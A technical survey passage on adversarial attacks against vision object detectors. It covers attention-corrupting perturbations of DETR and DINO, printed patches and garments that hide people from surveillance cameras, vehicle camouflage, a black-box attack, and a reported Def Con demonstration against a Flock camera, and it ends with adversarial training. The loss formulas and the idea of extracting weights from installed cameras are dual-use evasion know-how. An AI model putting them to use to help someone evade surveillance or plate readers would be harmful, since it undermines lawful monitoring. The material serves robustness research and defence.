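The backbone's last feature map enters the encoder as a list of tokens, one vector for each position on the map. An image whose shorter side is 800 pixels gives at least 625 tokens. Each encoder layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. For a token t, the layer then computes a logit for every token s in the image, including t itself:

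zₜₛ = qₜ · kₛ / √d

Here d is the length of the query. A softmax turns the logits of token t into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for t is the weighted sum of all values:

aₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / Σₛ′ exp(zₜₛ′)

oₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ

Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, do this in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to the token's existing vector, so the token keeps its own information.

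Suppose an image has only three tokens, which cover a dog's face, its body and the grass. The face token has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), and the three keys are (1, 1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 3, 1) and (0, −1, 2, 1). In a real model, each token's value is a vector, but here it is a single number that is high where there is evidence of a dog.

| | Face | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query · key | 4 | 6 | 0 |
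| Logit (divided by √4) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight, rounded | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Value | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The output for the face token is 8.3, most of which comes from the dog's body. If an attack raises the grass logit from 0 to 6, the grass token's weight rises to 0.94 and the output falls to 1.5, even though all three values are unchanged.

### Deformable attention in DINO

Comparing every token with every other is expensive. With 625 tokens, each head computes 390,625 logits per layer, and doubling the feature map's resolution in both directions multiplies this number by 16. Deformable DETR and a later detector called DINO avoid the comparison. For each token, they predict a few sampling points, for example four, and read the feature map only there:

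oₜ = Σₖ aₜₖ v(pₜ + Δpₜₖ)

Here pₜ is the token's position and Δpₜₖ is the offset to its k-th sampling point. The layer computes the offsets and logits by multiplying the token's vector by learned matrices, so there are no keys. A softmax again turns the logits into weights. If the face token had three sampling points with logits 2, 3 and 0, the weights would be the same as before, but they would apply to three predicted locations. The rest of the image would not directly affect the face token in that layer.

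### Patches that draw attention to themselves

The first attacks on the attention in DETR used visible patches. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, introduced Attention-Fool, which optimises a patch so that almost every query gives most of its weight to one token under the patch. If i is that token and n is the number of tokens, the attack raises the average logit

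L = (1/n) Σₜ zₜᵢ

For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues apply this loss to the first encoder layer and use the head with the highest value.

One token can attract so many queries because, in trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another. Moving a key toward the query cluster then makes it more similar to nearly all queries. Training also makes the attention logits more sensitive. In DETR's encoder, the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices (the most this product can stretch a vector) rises from about 1.3 before training to between 8 and 50 afterward, depending on the layer.

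An attack on the detector's output tends to miss the weakness in its attention weights. The gradient of an attention layer has one part that passes through the values and another that passes through the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found, on 100 images, that the part through the weights in DETR was typically 4% to 21% as large as the part through the values, so an ordinary PGD step mainly changes the values.

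The experiment tested four versions of DETR on 100 COCO images. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels, placed near the top-left corner and covering less than 0.64% of the image, was designed to make objects vanish. One version of the patch used only the class loss, and another used only the attention loss. A control run replaced the targeted token in the attacked feature map with the corresponding token from the clean image, then reran the rest of the detector. The table gives the mAP, and "fine" marks DETR versions with a feature map of twice the resolution.

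| Backbone | Clean | Class loss | Attention loss | Attention loss, token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 52.13 |
| ResNet-50, fine | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 53.48 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 50.71 |
| ResNet-101, fine | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 57.11 |

With this patch size, the attention loss did more damage than the class loss on all four detectors. On the basic ResNet-50 version, it was slightly weaker than the class loss with smaller patches, and combining the two losses still left an mAP of 21.03.

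Restoring a single token out of hundreds or thousands removed almost all of the damage from attacks using the attention loss. For attacks using the class loss, it changed mAP by at most about 4 points. This is good evidence that Attention-Fool works through the token it targets. The test does not fully separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values, because it restores both the token's key and its value.

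The same approach fails on deformable attention, where no token receives attention from all the others. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that a patch in the style of Attention-Fool hardly affected Deformable DETR, even at the largest size they tried. Their own attacks move the sampling points instead. The loss combines the squared distance between each sampling point and a target location with a term that raises the logits of those points. In the "collaborative" version, one patch redirects the sampling points to a second patch, whose pattern raises the detector's ordinary loss.

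The patches covered less than 0.4% of a 768 × 768 pixel image. The collaborative attack reduced average precision to 0%, as did a single patch that combined both tasks. Patches that only moved the sampling points had to be larger to do serious damage. The test set contained 40 images, so these figures are less precise than results on the full COCO validation set. In a detector that combines seven camera views, the attack also worked when the two patches were in different views, because each token has sampling points in every view.

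*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) presents a more recent patch attack. According to Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) in *Corrupting Attention*, the attack places a patch on an object and targets attention in both the encoder and the decoder.

### Learning where to concentrate a perturbation

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. AFOG adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. Despite its name, its loss does not involve the detector's attention. The "attention" is a separate map of weights over the image's pixels, which the attack learns together with the perturbation:

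x′ = clip( x + A ⊙ P )

P is the perturbation, A is the weight map and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A starts at 1 everywhere, and P starts with random values within the budget. At each step, AFOG computes a loss that compares the detector's class scores and boxes with its predictions on the clean image, then takes the gradient of that loss with respect to P and A. It updates P with a signed step, as in PGD, and A with a step proportional to the normalised gradient.

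With a budget of 8, an entry of 5 in P multiplied by a weight of 1.2 changes the pixel by 6. An entry of 8 with the same weight would change the pixel by 9.6, which clipping reduces to 8. The map can therefore strengthen the perturbation only where it is below the limit, but can weaken it anywhere.

AFOG has two variants. AFOG-V makes objects vanish by pushing the output toward an empty list, and AFOG-F fabricates objects by pushing the confidence of every candidate box toward 1. Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG and both variants on twelve transformer detectors and 5,000 COCO images, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the mAP. The entries beginning with "DINO" are the same detector with different backbones, two of which (ConvNeXt and InternImage) are convolutional designs newer than ResNet.

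| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
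| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Plain AFOG reduced mAP by a factor of 2.5 on DETA and about 14 on the most vulnerable detector. The 37.8-fold reduction that Yahn and colleagues highlight comes from AFOG-F on AlignDETR. EVA, which has more than a billion parameters, kept more of its accuracy than most of the other detectors but still lost at least 80% of it.

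AFOG-V was stronger than plain AFOG on every detector except the smaller DETR. The difference was largest on DETA, which brings back NMS and replaces one-to-one matching with an overlap-based rule. This probably gives DETA several usable boxes per object, as in Faster R-CNN. Plain AFOG pushes the detector's reported boxes away from their current predictions, which may leave a spare box intact, whereas AFOG-V suppresses every box.

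Most of these losses come from ordinary PGD on the output, and the learned map accounts for only a small part. Adding the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average, with the largest improvement, 30.6%, on InternImage. Without the map, the attack would leave InternImage with an mAP of roughly 10, compared with 7.3 with the map and 56.9 on clean images.

Yahn and colleagues also examined how AFOG affects the detector's own attention. In a photograph of an elephant, DETR's last encoder layer at first connected a point on the elephant to the rest of its body, but this connection was gone by the eighth step of the attack. In two images where the attack failed, the attention remained intact. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* likewise found that standard attacks on DETR's output change its self-attention maps considerably. Neither observation shows that the change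 in attention causes the missed detections, because damaged backbone features could cause both.

AFOG also works on detectors without a transformer encoder, so a detector does not need attention to be vulnerable to it. On PASCAL VOC, it reduced the mAP of SSD from 76.11 to 0.50 and the mAPs of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to below 3.

### Corrupting the attention of object tokens

*Corrupting Attention*, a preprint from August 2026, sets the loss directly on the encoder's attention but, unlike Attention-Fool, uses a faint perturbation of the whole image. Jayasundara and colleagues first run the detector on the clean image and keep every detection with a confidence above 0.5. All tokens whose positions fall inside one of these boxes form the set O of object tokens. For each of them, the attack takes the row of clean logits and computes a corrupted target row z*, which stays fixed from then on.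 It then minimises

L = (1 / (H · |O| · S)) Σₕ Σₜ∈O Σₛ ( zₜₛ(x′) − z*ₜₛ )²

where H is the number of heads, |O| the number of object tokens and S the number of tokens in the image. For DINO, S is the number of sampling points. The loss contains no boxes or class scores, although the attack needs the clean detections to find the object tokens. By default, it applies to the last encoder layer.

Jayasundara and colleagues compare four ways of choosing the target. The table shows each one for the face token from the earlier example, whose clean logits z are 2, 3 and 0. The weights and outputs are what the token would have if the attack reached its target exactly and left the values unchanged.

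| Target | Formula | Logits | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | zₛ | 2, 3, 0 | 0.26, 0.71, 0.04 | 8.3 |
| Dispersion | z*ₛ = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.3 |
| Re-ranking | z*ₛ = max(z) − zₛ | 1, 0, 3 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.84 | 2.3 |
| Permutation | z*ₛ = z_π(s), for a random shuffle π | 0, 2, 3 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 | 3.1 |
| Peak-suppression | z*ₛ = max(z) where zₛ is smallest, min(z) elsewhere | 0, 0, 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 1.7 |

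Dispersion gives every object token the same average of all values. Re-ranking reverses the order of the attention weights, so background such as grass gets the highest weight and the object's body the lowest. Permutation keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens. Peak-suppression moves the highest logit to the token that had the lowest and makes all the others equal.

The loss uses logits because the softmax weakens the gradient. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is about 0.03 for the grass and would be about 0.000006 if the body's logit were 12 instead of 3. The derivative of a logit with respect to itself is always 1.

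PGD's signed step ignores the gradient's overall size, so a small gradient alone would not stop the attack. But the attack sums gradients from many tokens and heads, and those with one dominant weight would contribute almost nothing. In the experiments, targeting softmax weights instead of logits raised DETR's mAP under attack from 0.97 to 7.96 for dispersion and from 1.28 to 7.45 for re-ranking. Lovisotto and colleagues had found a similar difference in ViT-B, an image classifier. A patch optimised with a loss on the softmax weights reduced accuracy to 17.5%, while Attention-Fool reduced it to 0.1%.

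The main tests used COCO's 5,000 validation images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. The table gives the mAP, with random noise of the same budget as a control.

| Detector | Clean | Random noise | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak-suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

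On DETR, attacking any of the four targets reduced mAP more than AFOG, which left it at 4.1. The attack still beat full-strength AFOG with a quarter of the budget or half the steps.

The lead on DINO is smaller than Jayasundara and colleagues suggest. They give 7.3 as the best earlier result on Swin-L, but that is the figure for plain AFOG. AFOG-V had already reached 2.4 on the same detector with the same budget, compared with 1.44 for re-ranking. They also tested dispersion on eight detectors that Yahn and colleagues had attacked, which allows a wider comparison with AFOG-V:

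| Detector | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion is clearly stronger on the two DETR models, but AFOG-V is stronger on all six versions of DINO, even though it uses only the detector's output. Re-ranking might change the DINO result, but Jayasundara and colleagues report it for only one DINO model, Swin-L. The AFOG-V figures come from Yahn and colleagues' own tests, so small differences in setup could matter where the scores are close.

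### Separating attention from the backbone

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, mainly because attacks on four very different targets all make detection collapse, while random noise does not. As in every earlier comparison of this kind, the noise result shows that the perturbation has to be optimised. But the noise was not optimised against any part of the detector, so it can't identify which part fails.

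The attack can change the logits only by changing pixels, which pass through the backbone first. The queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a perturbation that strongly changes the queries and keys will usually change the values too. Another possible explanation for the similar results across the four targets is therefore that each one forces a large change in the backbone's features, which may be enough to stop the detector from working, whatever happens to the attention.

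The results for different encoder layers fit this explanation. The table gives DETR's mAP when the attack applies dispersion to one layer or to all six.

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The logits in layer 1 are computed directly from the backbone's tokens and their positions, before any attention, so attacking them is in effect attacking backbone features. This attack leaves the detector with lower accuracy than AFOG does. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the stronger result for layer 6 to its direct connection to the decoder. But layer 6 adds its attention output to each token's existing vector, so if the first five layers were intact, uniform attention weights in the sixth would still leave the decoder much information about an object. An mAP of 0.97 suggests that the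 perturbation also damages the tokens.

The case for attention is weaker still in DINO. DINO computes its attention logits by multiplying the token's vector by a learned matrix, so a loss on the logits is a loss on certain combinations of features. Uniform weights should also do limited harm, because the sampling points usually lie near the token and would still cover much of the same object. Yet dispersion lowered mAP from 56.8 to 4.73 with a Swin-L backbone.

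Perturbations computed on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the mAP of DINO with the same type of backbone from 49.2 to 12.19, while AFOG lowered it to 17.81. Perturbations computed on DINO lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 12.35, while AFOG lowered it to 13.20. The two detectors compute attention differently, so their similar backbones are at least as likely as attention to explain the transfer. Ding and colleagues' feature attack, computed on the backbone of a Faster R-CNN, brought DETR's mAP close to zero without using attention, though it took 200 steps and the images were different.

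Some of the results support attention as a target. On DETR, dispersion beat both AFOG and AFOG-V by a wide margin, and the last encoder layer was a better target than the first. Setting a loss on the encoder's logits is therefore effective against a detector with dense attention. However, the preprint has no control that tests whether the altered attention is what makes detection fail.

The most direct control would be to replace the last layer's attention weights for the object tokens with uniform ones, leave the image and all values unchanged, and measure mAP. If mAP stayed near 42, uniform attention in that layer could not explain the collapse. A drop to nearly 1 would show that uniform attention alone is enough to cause it.

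Another control would swap components between a clean and an attacked run, as Lovisotto and colleagues did with single tokens. Running the attacked image with the clean attention weights in every encoder layer would show how much accuracy recovers when only those weights are restored. The reverse test, with attacked weights and clean values, would show how much damage the weights do alone. For DINO, the swap would also have to include the sampling points.

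A third test would run PGD with the same budget and number of steps, but maximise the change in the tokens that enter the encoder, with no attention term. If this also reduced DETR's mAP to about 1, the attention loss would have no special advantage. Running the attention-based perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone would also be useful, since encoder attention could not contribute to any large loss of accuracy there.

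## Printed patches and attacks made without access to the network

The attacks in the previous sections change the pixels of a digital image, mostly using gradients from the detector itself. A person in front of a street camera can change only the physical scene, and usually does not know which network processes the video. These limits are separate, and most printed patches face only the first. They are white-box attacks because researchers compute the pattern on a network they have full access to, then test the printed patch on footage with the same network.

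### A patch that hides people

Early printed attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide people, who vary far more, from YOLOv2. Their printed patch is about 40 cm wide, and a person holds it in front of the body. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser changes the patch's pixels to lower

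L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, and α and β set the weight of the other two terms, which make the pattern suitable for printing and filming:

L_nps = Σₚ min_c | p − c |

L_tv = Σᵢⱼ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The printability term L_nps measures how far each pixel p is from the nearest colour c that a printer can reproduce. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 100 and 180, a pixel of 120 would add 20 to the loss and a pixel of 175 would add 5. The smoothness term L_tv compares each pixel with two of its neighbours. A pixel of 100 adds 5 if those neighbours are 103 and 104, and 50 if they are 130 and 140. Smooth patterns survive filming better because distance and blur erase pixel-sized detail.

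A pattern optimised for one photograph could fail when the person turned or the light changed. To find a patch that works on average across varied conditions, Thys and colleagues pasted it onto many photographs of people during the optimisation, each time with a random size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise.

They tested several patches on photographs of pedestrians, again with random variations. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected.

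| Patch | People detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Optimised against the class score | 77.58 |
| Optimised against class score × objectness | 39.31 |
| Optimised against objectness | 26.46 |

The first figure is 100 by definition, because YOLOv2's own detections served as the correct answers. Covering part of the body with a random patch lowers the figure by about 13 points, and optimising the patch against objectness lowers it by another 61. Choi and Tian later found that targeting objectness had the same advantage in digital attacks on YOLOv4.

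All of these figures come from patches pasted in digitally. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well" if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. They acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### AdvSerial: clothing seen from above

Surveillance cameras usually film people from above as they walk, turn and swing their arms. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computes a pattern for whole garments under these conditions. It uses a differentiable renderer, which draws a 3D model so that gradients can flow from the image back to the texture of the clothes. The training images include rendered sequences of a moving person, single poses and ordinary photographs.

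One loss is the confidence of the box that best fits the person. Another, the serial loss, favours long unbroken runs of missed frames:

L_serial = 1 − Σₜ wₜŜₜ / Σₜ wₜ

Ŝₜ is close to 1 if the objectness in frame t is below the detection threshold and close to 0 if it is above. The weight wₜ grows with the number of missed frames immediately before frame t. In a simplified version, the weight is 1 plus that number. If the detector misses a person in three frames and detects them in the fourth, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the loss is 4/10, or 0.4. If it detects the person only in the first frame, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 1/7, or about 0.14. Both sequences contain one detection, but the loss is almost three times as high when the detection follows three misses.

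Huang and colleagues say the pattern works by semantic feature suppression, meaning that it weakens the internal features by which the network recognises a person, whereas some other patches draw the network's response toward themselves. But both losses use only the detector's output, so AdvSerial is not a feature-targeted attack, and the evidence for suppression is indirect. In a t-SNE plot of YOLOv5's features, images with the pattern shifted away from clean ones, though the two groups partly overlapped. Heat maps no longer followed the outline of the body. The average size of the features was 3.21 with AdvSerial and 3.42 to 3.63 with three other patterns, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary clothes. Attacks on the output also change the features, so the suppression may be only a side effect.

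For the physical test, volunteers wore printed garments in front of a commercial surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. A detection counted as failed if the class was wrong or if the confidence or the IoU was 0.5 or less. A pattern computed on a small YOLOv5 model made that model fail on 392 of 525 images (74.7%) and lowered its mean confidence for the person from 84.3% to 39.4%. In simulation, with rendered clothes, the success rate on this model was 89.9%, about 15 points higher than with real clothes.

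A mean confidence of 39.4% suggests that many of the missed people still had scores not far below the 0.5 threshold. A camera operator could recover some of them by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

Movement also weakened the attack. YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 8.7% of cases when they stood still but in 35.6% when they walked, compared with 100% in ordinary clothes. In a separate simulation of different weather, patterns computed on five detectors succeeded in 29% to 46% of cases on a sunny day and 54% to 79% on a clear night. The night figures overstate the patterns' effect, because the detector missed 31% of people at night even without a pattern, compared with 6% in sunshine.

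Huang and colleagues also measured the effect on trackers in simulated video. The failure rate of ByteTrack, which depends on a detector for every frame, rose from 8.5% to 89.5%. The failure rate of SiamRPN++, which follows a person by comparing each frame with an initial picture and needs no detector, rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%.

### The cost of not knowing the detector

The 74.7% figure is a white-box result. Huang and colleagues measured transfer by testing patterns made using each of five detectors on the other four. The table combines their main transfer figures with two white-box results.

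| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 (white-box) | 89.85 |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 (white-box) | 89.71 |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05 |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74.10–74.67 |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90 |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90 |

Against YOLOv2, a pattern computed on YOLOv5 loses less than 3 points of success rate compared with one computed on YOLOv2 itself, and a pattern computed on Deformable DETR loses about 15. Patterns computed on a YOLO model transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN, with a success rate of 3.81% in the worst case. This is no better than an unoptimised garment, since plain white, plain grey and random patterns made Faster R-CNN miss 5% to 6% of people in a related test.

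Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to detection heads and training objectives, which vary between families of detectors. Similar backbones explained much of the transfer in digital attacks, but they cannot explain the success of the Deformable DETR pattern, because Deformable DETR has a ResNet-50 backbone and the YOLO models do not.

One of their other results conflicts with the last row. In a comparison of published patches, all computed on YOLOv2, AdvSerial reached 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, far above the transfer test's maximum of 29.90%. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The seven rival patches reached between 20% and 30% on Faster R-CNN in the same comparison, which makes the lower range more believable. One of these, the patch by Thys and colleagues, reached 52.57% on YOLOv2 and 25.71% on Faster R-CNN.

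A pattern can also fail on a newer model of the same family. With the pattern computed on YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, the smallest YOLOv8 model still found 63.8% of people and the smallest YOLOv10 model found 67.1%. The smallest YOLOv12 model, from 2025, found 92.4%, about as many as with the older patches.

### Computing one pattern on several networks

Thys and colleagues suggested in 2019 that optimising a patch on several architectures at once might improve transfer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised camouflage for a car this way in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, with objectives on both the output and the internal features.

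They favour networks whose gradients differ, because two networks with nearly the same gradient add little to each other. To measure similarity, they compute each network's gradient on the same image and take the cosine similarity between pairs. The four they selected were YOLOv3, a detector with a ConvNeXt backbone, one with a Swin Transformer, and ViTDet, which also uses a transformer. Adding a fifth network brought almost no improvement.

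Different gradients can cancel each other, so Liu and colleagues realign and rescale them within small regions of the texture before adding them. They also give more weight to networks that resist the attack.

The output loss lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car, whatever its class. The feature loss uses the mean μₗ and the variance σₗ² of the activations on the car in each of K layers:

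L_fea = (1/K) Σₗ log( 1 + μₗ² + √(σₗ² + ε) )

Here ε is a small constant for numerical stability. Suppose one layer has four activations on the car, with the values 0, 0, 8 and 0. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 12, so the layer's term is about 2.14. If all four become 2, the mean is unchanged but the variance is 0, and the term falls to 1.61. If all four become 0, it falls to 0. The attack can therefore reduce its loss both by weakening the features and by flattening the peaks that mark a wheel or a window.

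Liu and colleagues used a driving simulator to measure how often the camouflage pushed the detector's confidence below 50%. They also repeated the optimisation, leaving out one loss at a time. The last two columns show results for detectors that they did not use to compute the pattern.

| Losses used | Four attacked networks | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.81 | 82.08 | 79.99 |
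| No feature loss | 57.91 | 68.75 | 64.93 |
| No output loss | 40.71 | 41.68 | 46.95 |
| No smoothness loss | 63.67 | 67.90 | 66.45 |

Combining the feature loss with the output loss transfers much better than using either alone. Adding the feature loss gained 19 points on the attacked networks and only 13 to 15 on the others, so it seems to strengthen the attack in general. This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' explanation that the feature loss prevents the pattern from overfitting to the attacked networks. The feature loss alone also transferred worse than the output loss alone, which is further evidence against the idea that attacks on features always transfer better.

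The selection favours networks that differ from the rest, and these may be harder to attack. The higher success rates on unfamiliar networks therefore do not mean that access is a disadvantage.

In the physical test, on a 1:18 scale model car, the rates fell by about 10 points, to 65.7% on the attacked networks and about 71% to 73% on the others. These figures are not directly comparable with AdvSerial's, because a car is rigid and the camouflage covers its surface, while clothes fold and leave the head and hands visible. The results show that a physical pattern can work on detectors its makers did not use, if the makers have full access to several varied substitutes.

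### Using only the detector's answers

An attacker without a substitute network has to query the detector. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presented BlackCAtt, which needs only the boxes and labels that a detector returns. Unlike the patches above, BlackCAtt alters a digital image and produces nothing printable.

BlackCAtt first finds a minimal set of pixels that still produces the label when everything else is masked. In a photograph of a cat, for example, it hides different parts of the image, checks each time whether the detector still reports a cat, and uses the results to rank the pixels by importance and select the set. It then adds noise only to these pixels, trying different strengths and areas, and keeps the least visible change that works.

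In about 62% of the images tested on YOLO11, the set included some background outside the predicted box. Slightly changing the background beside a cat can therefore make the detector miss the cat.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues used COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. The table gives success rates on the smallest YOLO11 model for changes whose visibility, as estimated by a separate network, was below a fixed limit. The two versions of BlackCAtt rank pixels differently.

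| Method | Object removed (%) | Label changed (%) | Object added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the whole image | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Noise around the edge of the box | 9.96 | 4.43 | 23.08 |
| BlackCAtt, blended ranking | 28.39 | 17.20 | 49.80 |
| BlackCAtt, DRISE ranking | 32.67 | 21.82 | 53.31 |

BlackCAtt also uses noise, so its advantage comes from where it places that noise. Good placement partly makes up for the noise having no useful direction, but white-box attacks such as TOG are still far stronger.

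The method is also slow, needing about 2,125 calls to the detector per image to find the pixel set. Square Attack, a standard black-box attack that also uses the confidence scores, needed 274 calls on average to remove an object and succeeded in 27.7% of cases. Restricting Square Attack to BlackCAtt's pixels lowered its success rate slightly, to 24.0%, but the attack changed only a small part of the image instead of nearly all of it.

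RT-DETR resisted BlackCAtt better than the other detectors did. Images with several objects were also harder to attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe their results on 200 such images as similar, but in their supplement the removal rate fell to 5% under one of the two limits and reached at most 16% under the other. A street scene usually contains several objects and changes with every frame, so an attacker would have to repeat thousands of queries for each frame.

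### The patterned Toyota and the Flock camera

For a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a printed pattern from his project noRecognition. The target was a camera made by Flock, whose licence plate readers are widespread in the United States. According to the project, as reported in Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the car drove past the camera on 7 August without triggering an alert, although the camera recorded it on video.

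The project also claims 31.7 million trials against eleven targets, but reports differ on what the targets were. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes them as open-source algorithms, while Telecinco's *Un experto en ciberseguridad crea un estampado para coches* (2026) quotes the project's website as saying the models are "in production". Success against an open-source model would not show that the attack works on a commercial camera, which may run different weights and software.

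Assodigitale reports that the project's published measurements are digital, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. In the best result on a detector extracted from a real camera, the detector failed to detect in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). The project reports 90% on YOLOv5. It has not shown that any single pattern works against all eleven models.

There is much less evidence for the claim about the Flock camera itself. Caradisiac's *Ce hacker a trouvé comment rendre une Toyota Yaris presque invisible* notes that there has been only one public test, and the project has not released the camera's alert logs. A missing alert could also result from an ordinary camera error. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. To separate the pattern's effect from such errors, someone would have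 to drive the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the wrap, and publish the logs.

Extracting the detector may matter more than the demonstration. A camera maker can keep its network secret, but the software has to run on a device installed in public. Once someone copies the weights from one device, every camera running the same model is exposed to white-box attacks, and the poor transfer of attacks between networks no longer protects it.

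## Adversarial training of detectors

Adversarial training trains a detector to withstand white-box attacks by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the correct boxes and labels for the attacked images. A camera maker can use this defense when its network has leaked and secrecy no longer protects it.

### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss under attack:

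min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector, y is the set of correct boxes and labels for image x, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the budget ε can cause.

Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.2 on clean images and 3.0 under the worst perturbations, and another has 0.6 and 1.1. The first set is better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under the adversarial one, even though its loss on clean images is three times as high. The adversarial objective has no separate term for clean images, so we should expect some loss of clean accuracy.

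Computing the inner maximum exactly is intractable for a deep network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD. The detector is therefore trained only on the perturbations that the chosen attack finds. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a weight update with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as one in standard training.

### Choosing between the class loss and the box loss

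*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) was an early attempt to apply adversarial training to detectors. It worked mainly with SSD, whose loss has a class term and a box term. Attacking either term harmed both class and box predictions, because both depend on the same backbone. But the two terms gave each pixel gradients of different size and direction, so a perturbation computed from their sum is a compromise between the two attacks.

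An example with three pixels and a budget of 8 shows the problem. The class loss has gradients of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, and the box loss has gradients of −0.1, +0.3 and +0.2. If the losses were linear, the three possible attacks would change them as follows.

| Attack computed from | Pixel changes | Class loss | Box loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss | +8, −8, +8 | +6.4 | −1.6 | +4.8 |
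| Box loss | −8, +8, +8 | −3.2 | +4.8 | +1.6 |
| Sum of both | +8, +8, +8 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +8.0 |

Zhang and Wang's method uses only the first two attacks. For each training image, it starts from a random point within the budget and takes one FGSM step to increase the class loss and, separately, one to increase the box loss. It then trains on the attacked version with the higher total loss, which in this example is the one from the class attack.

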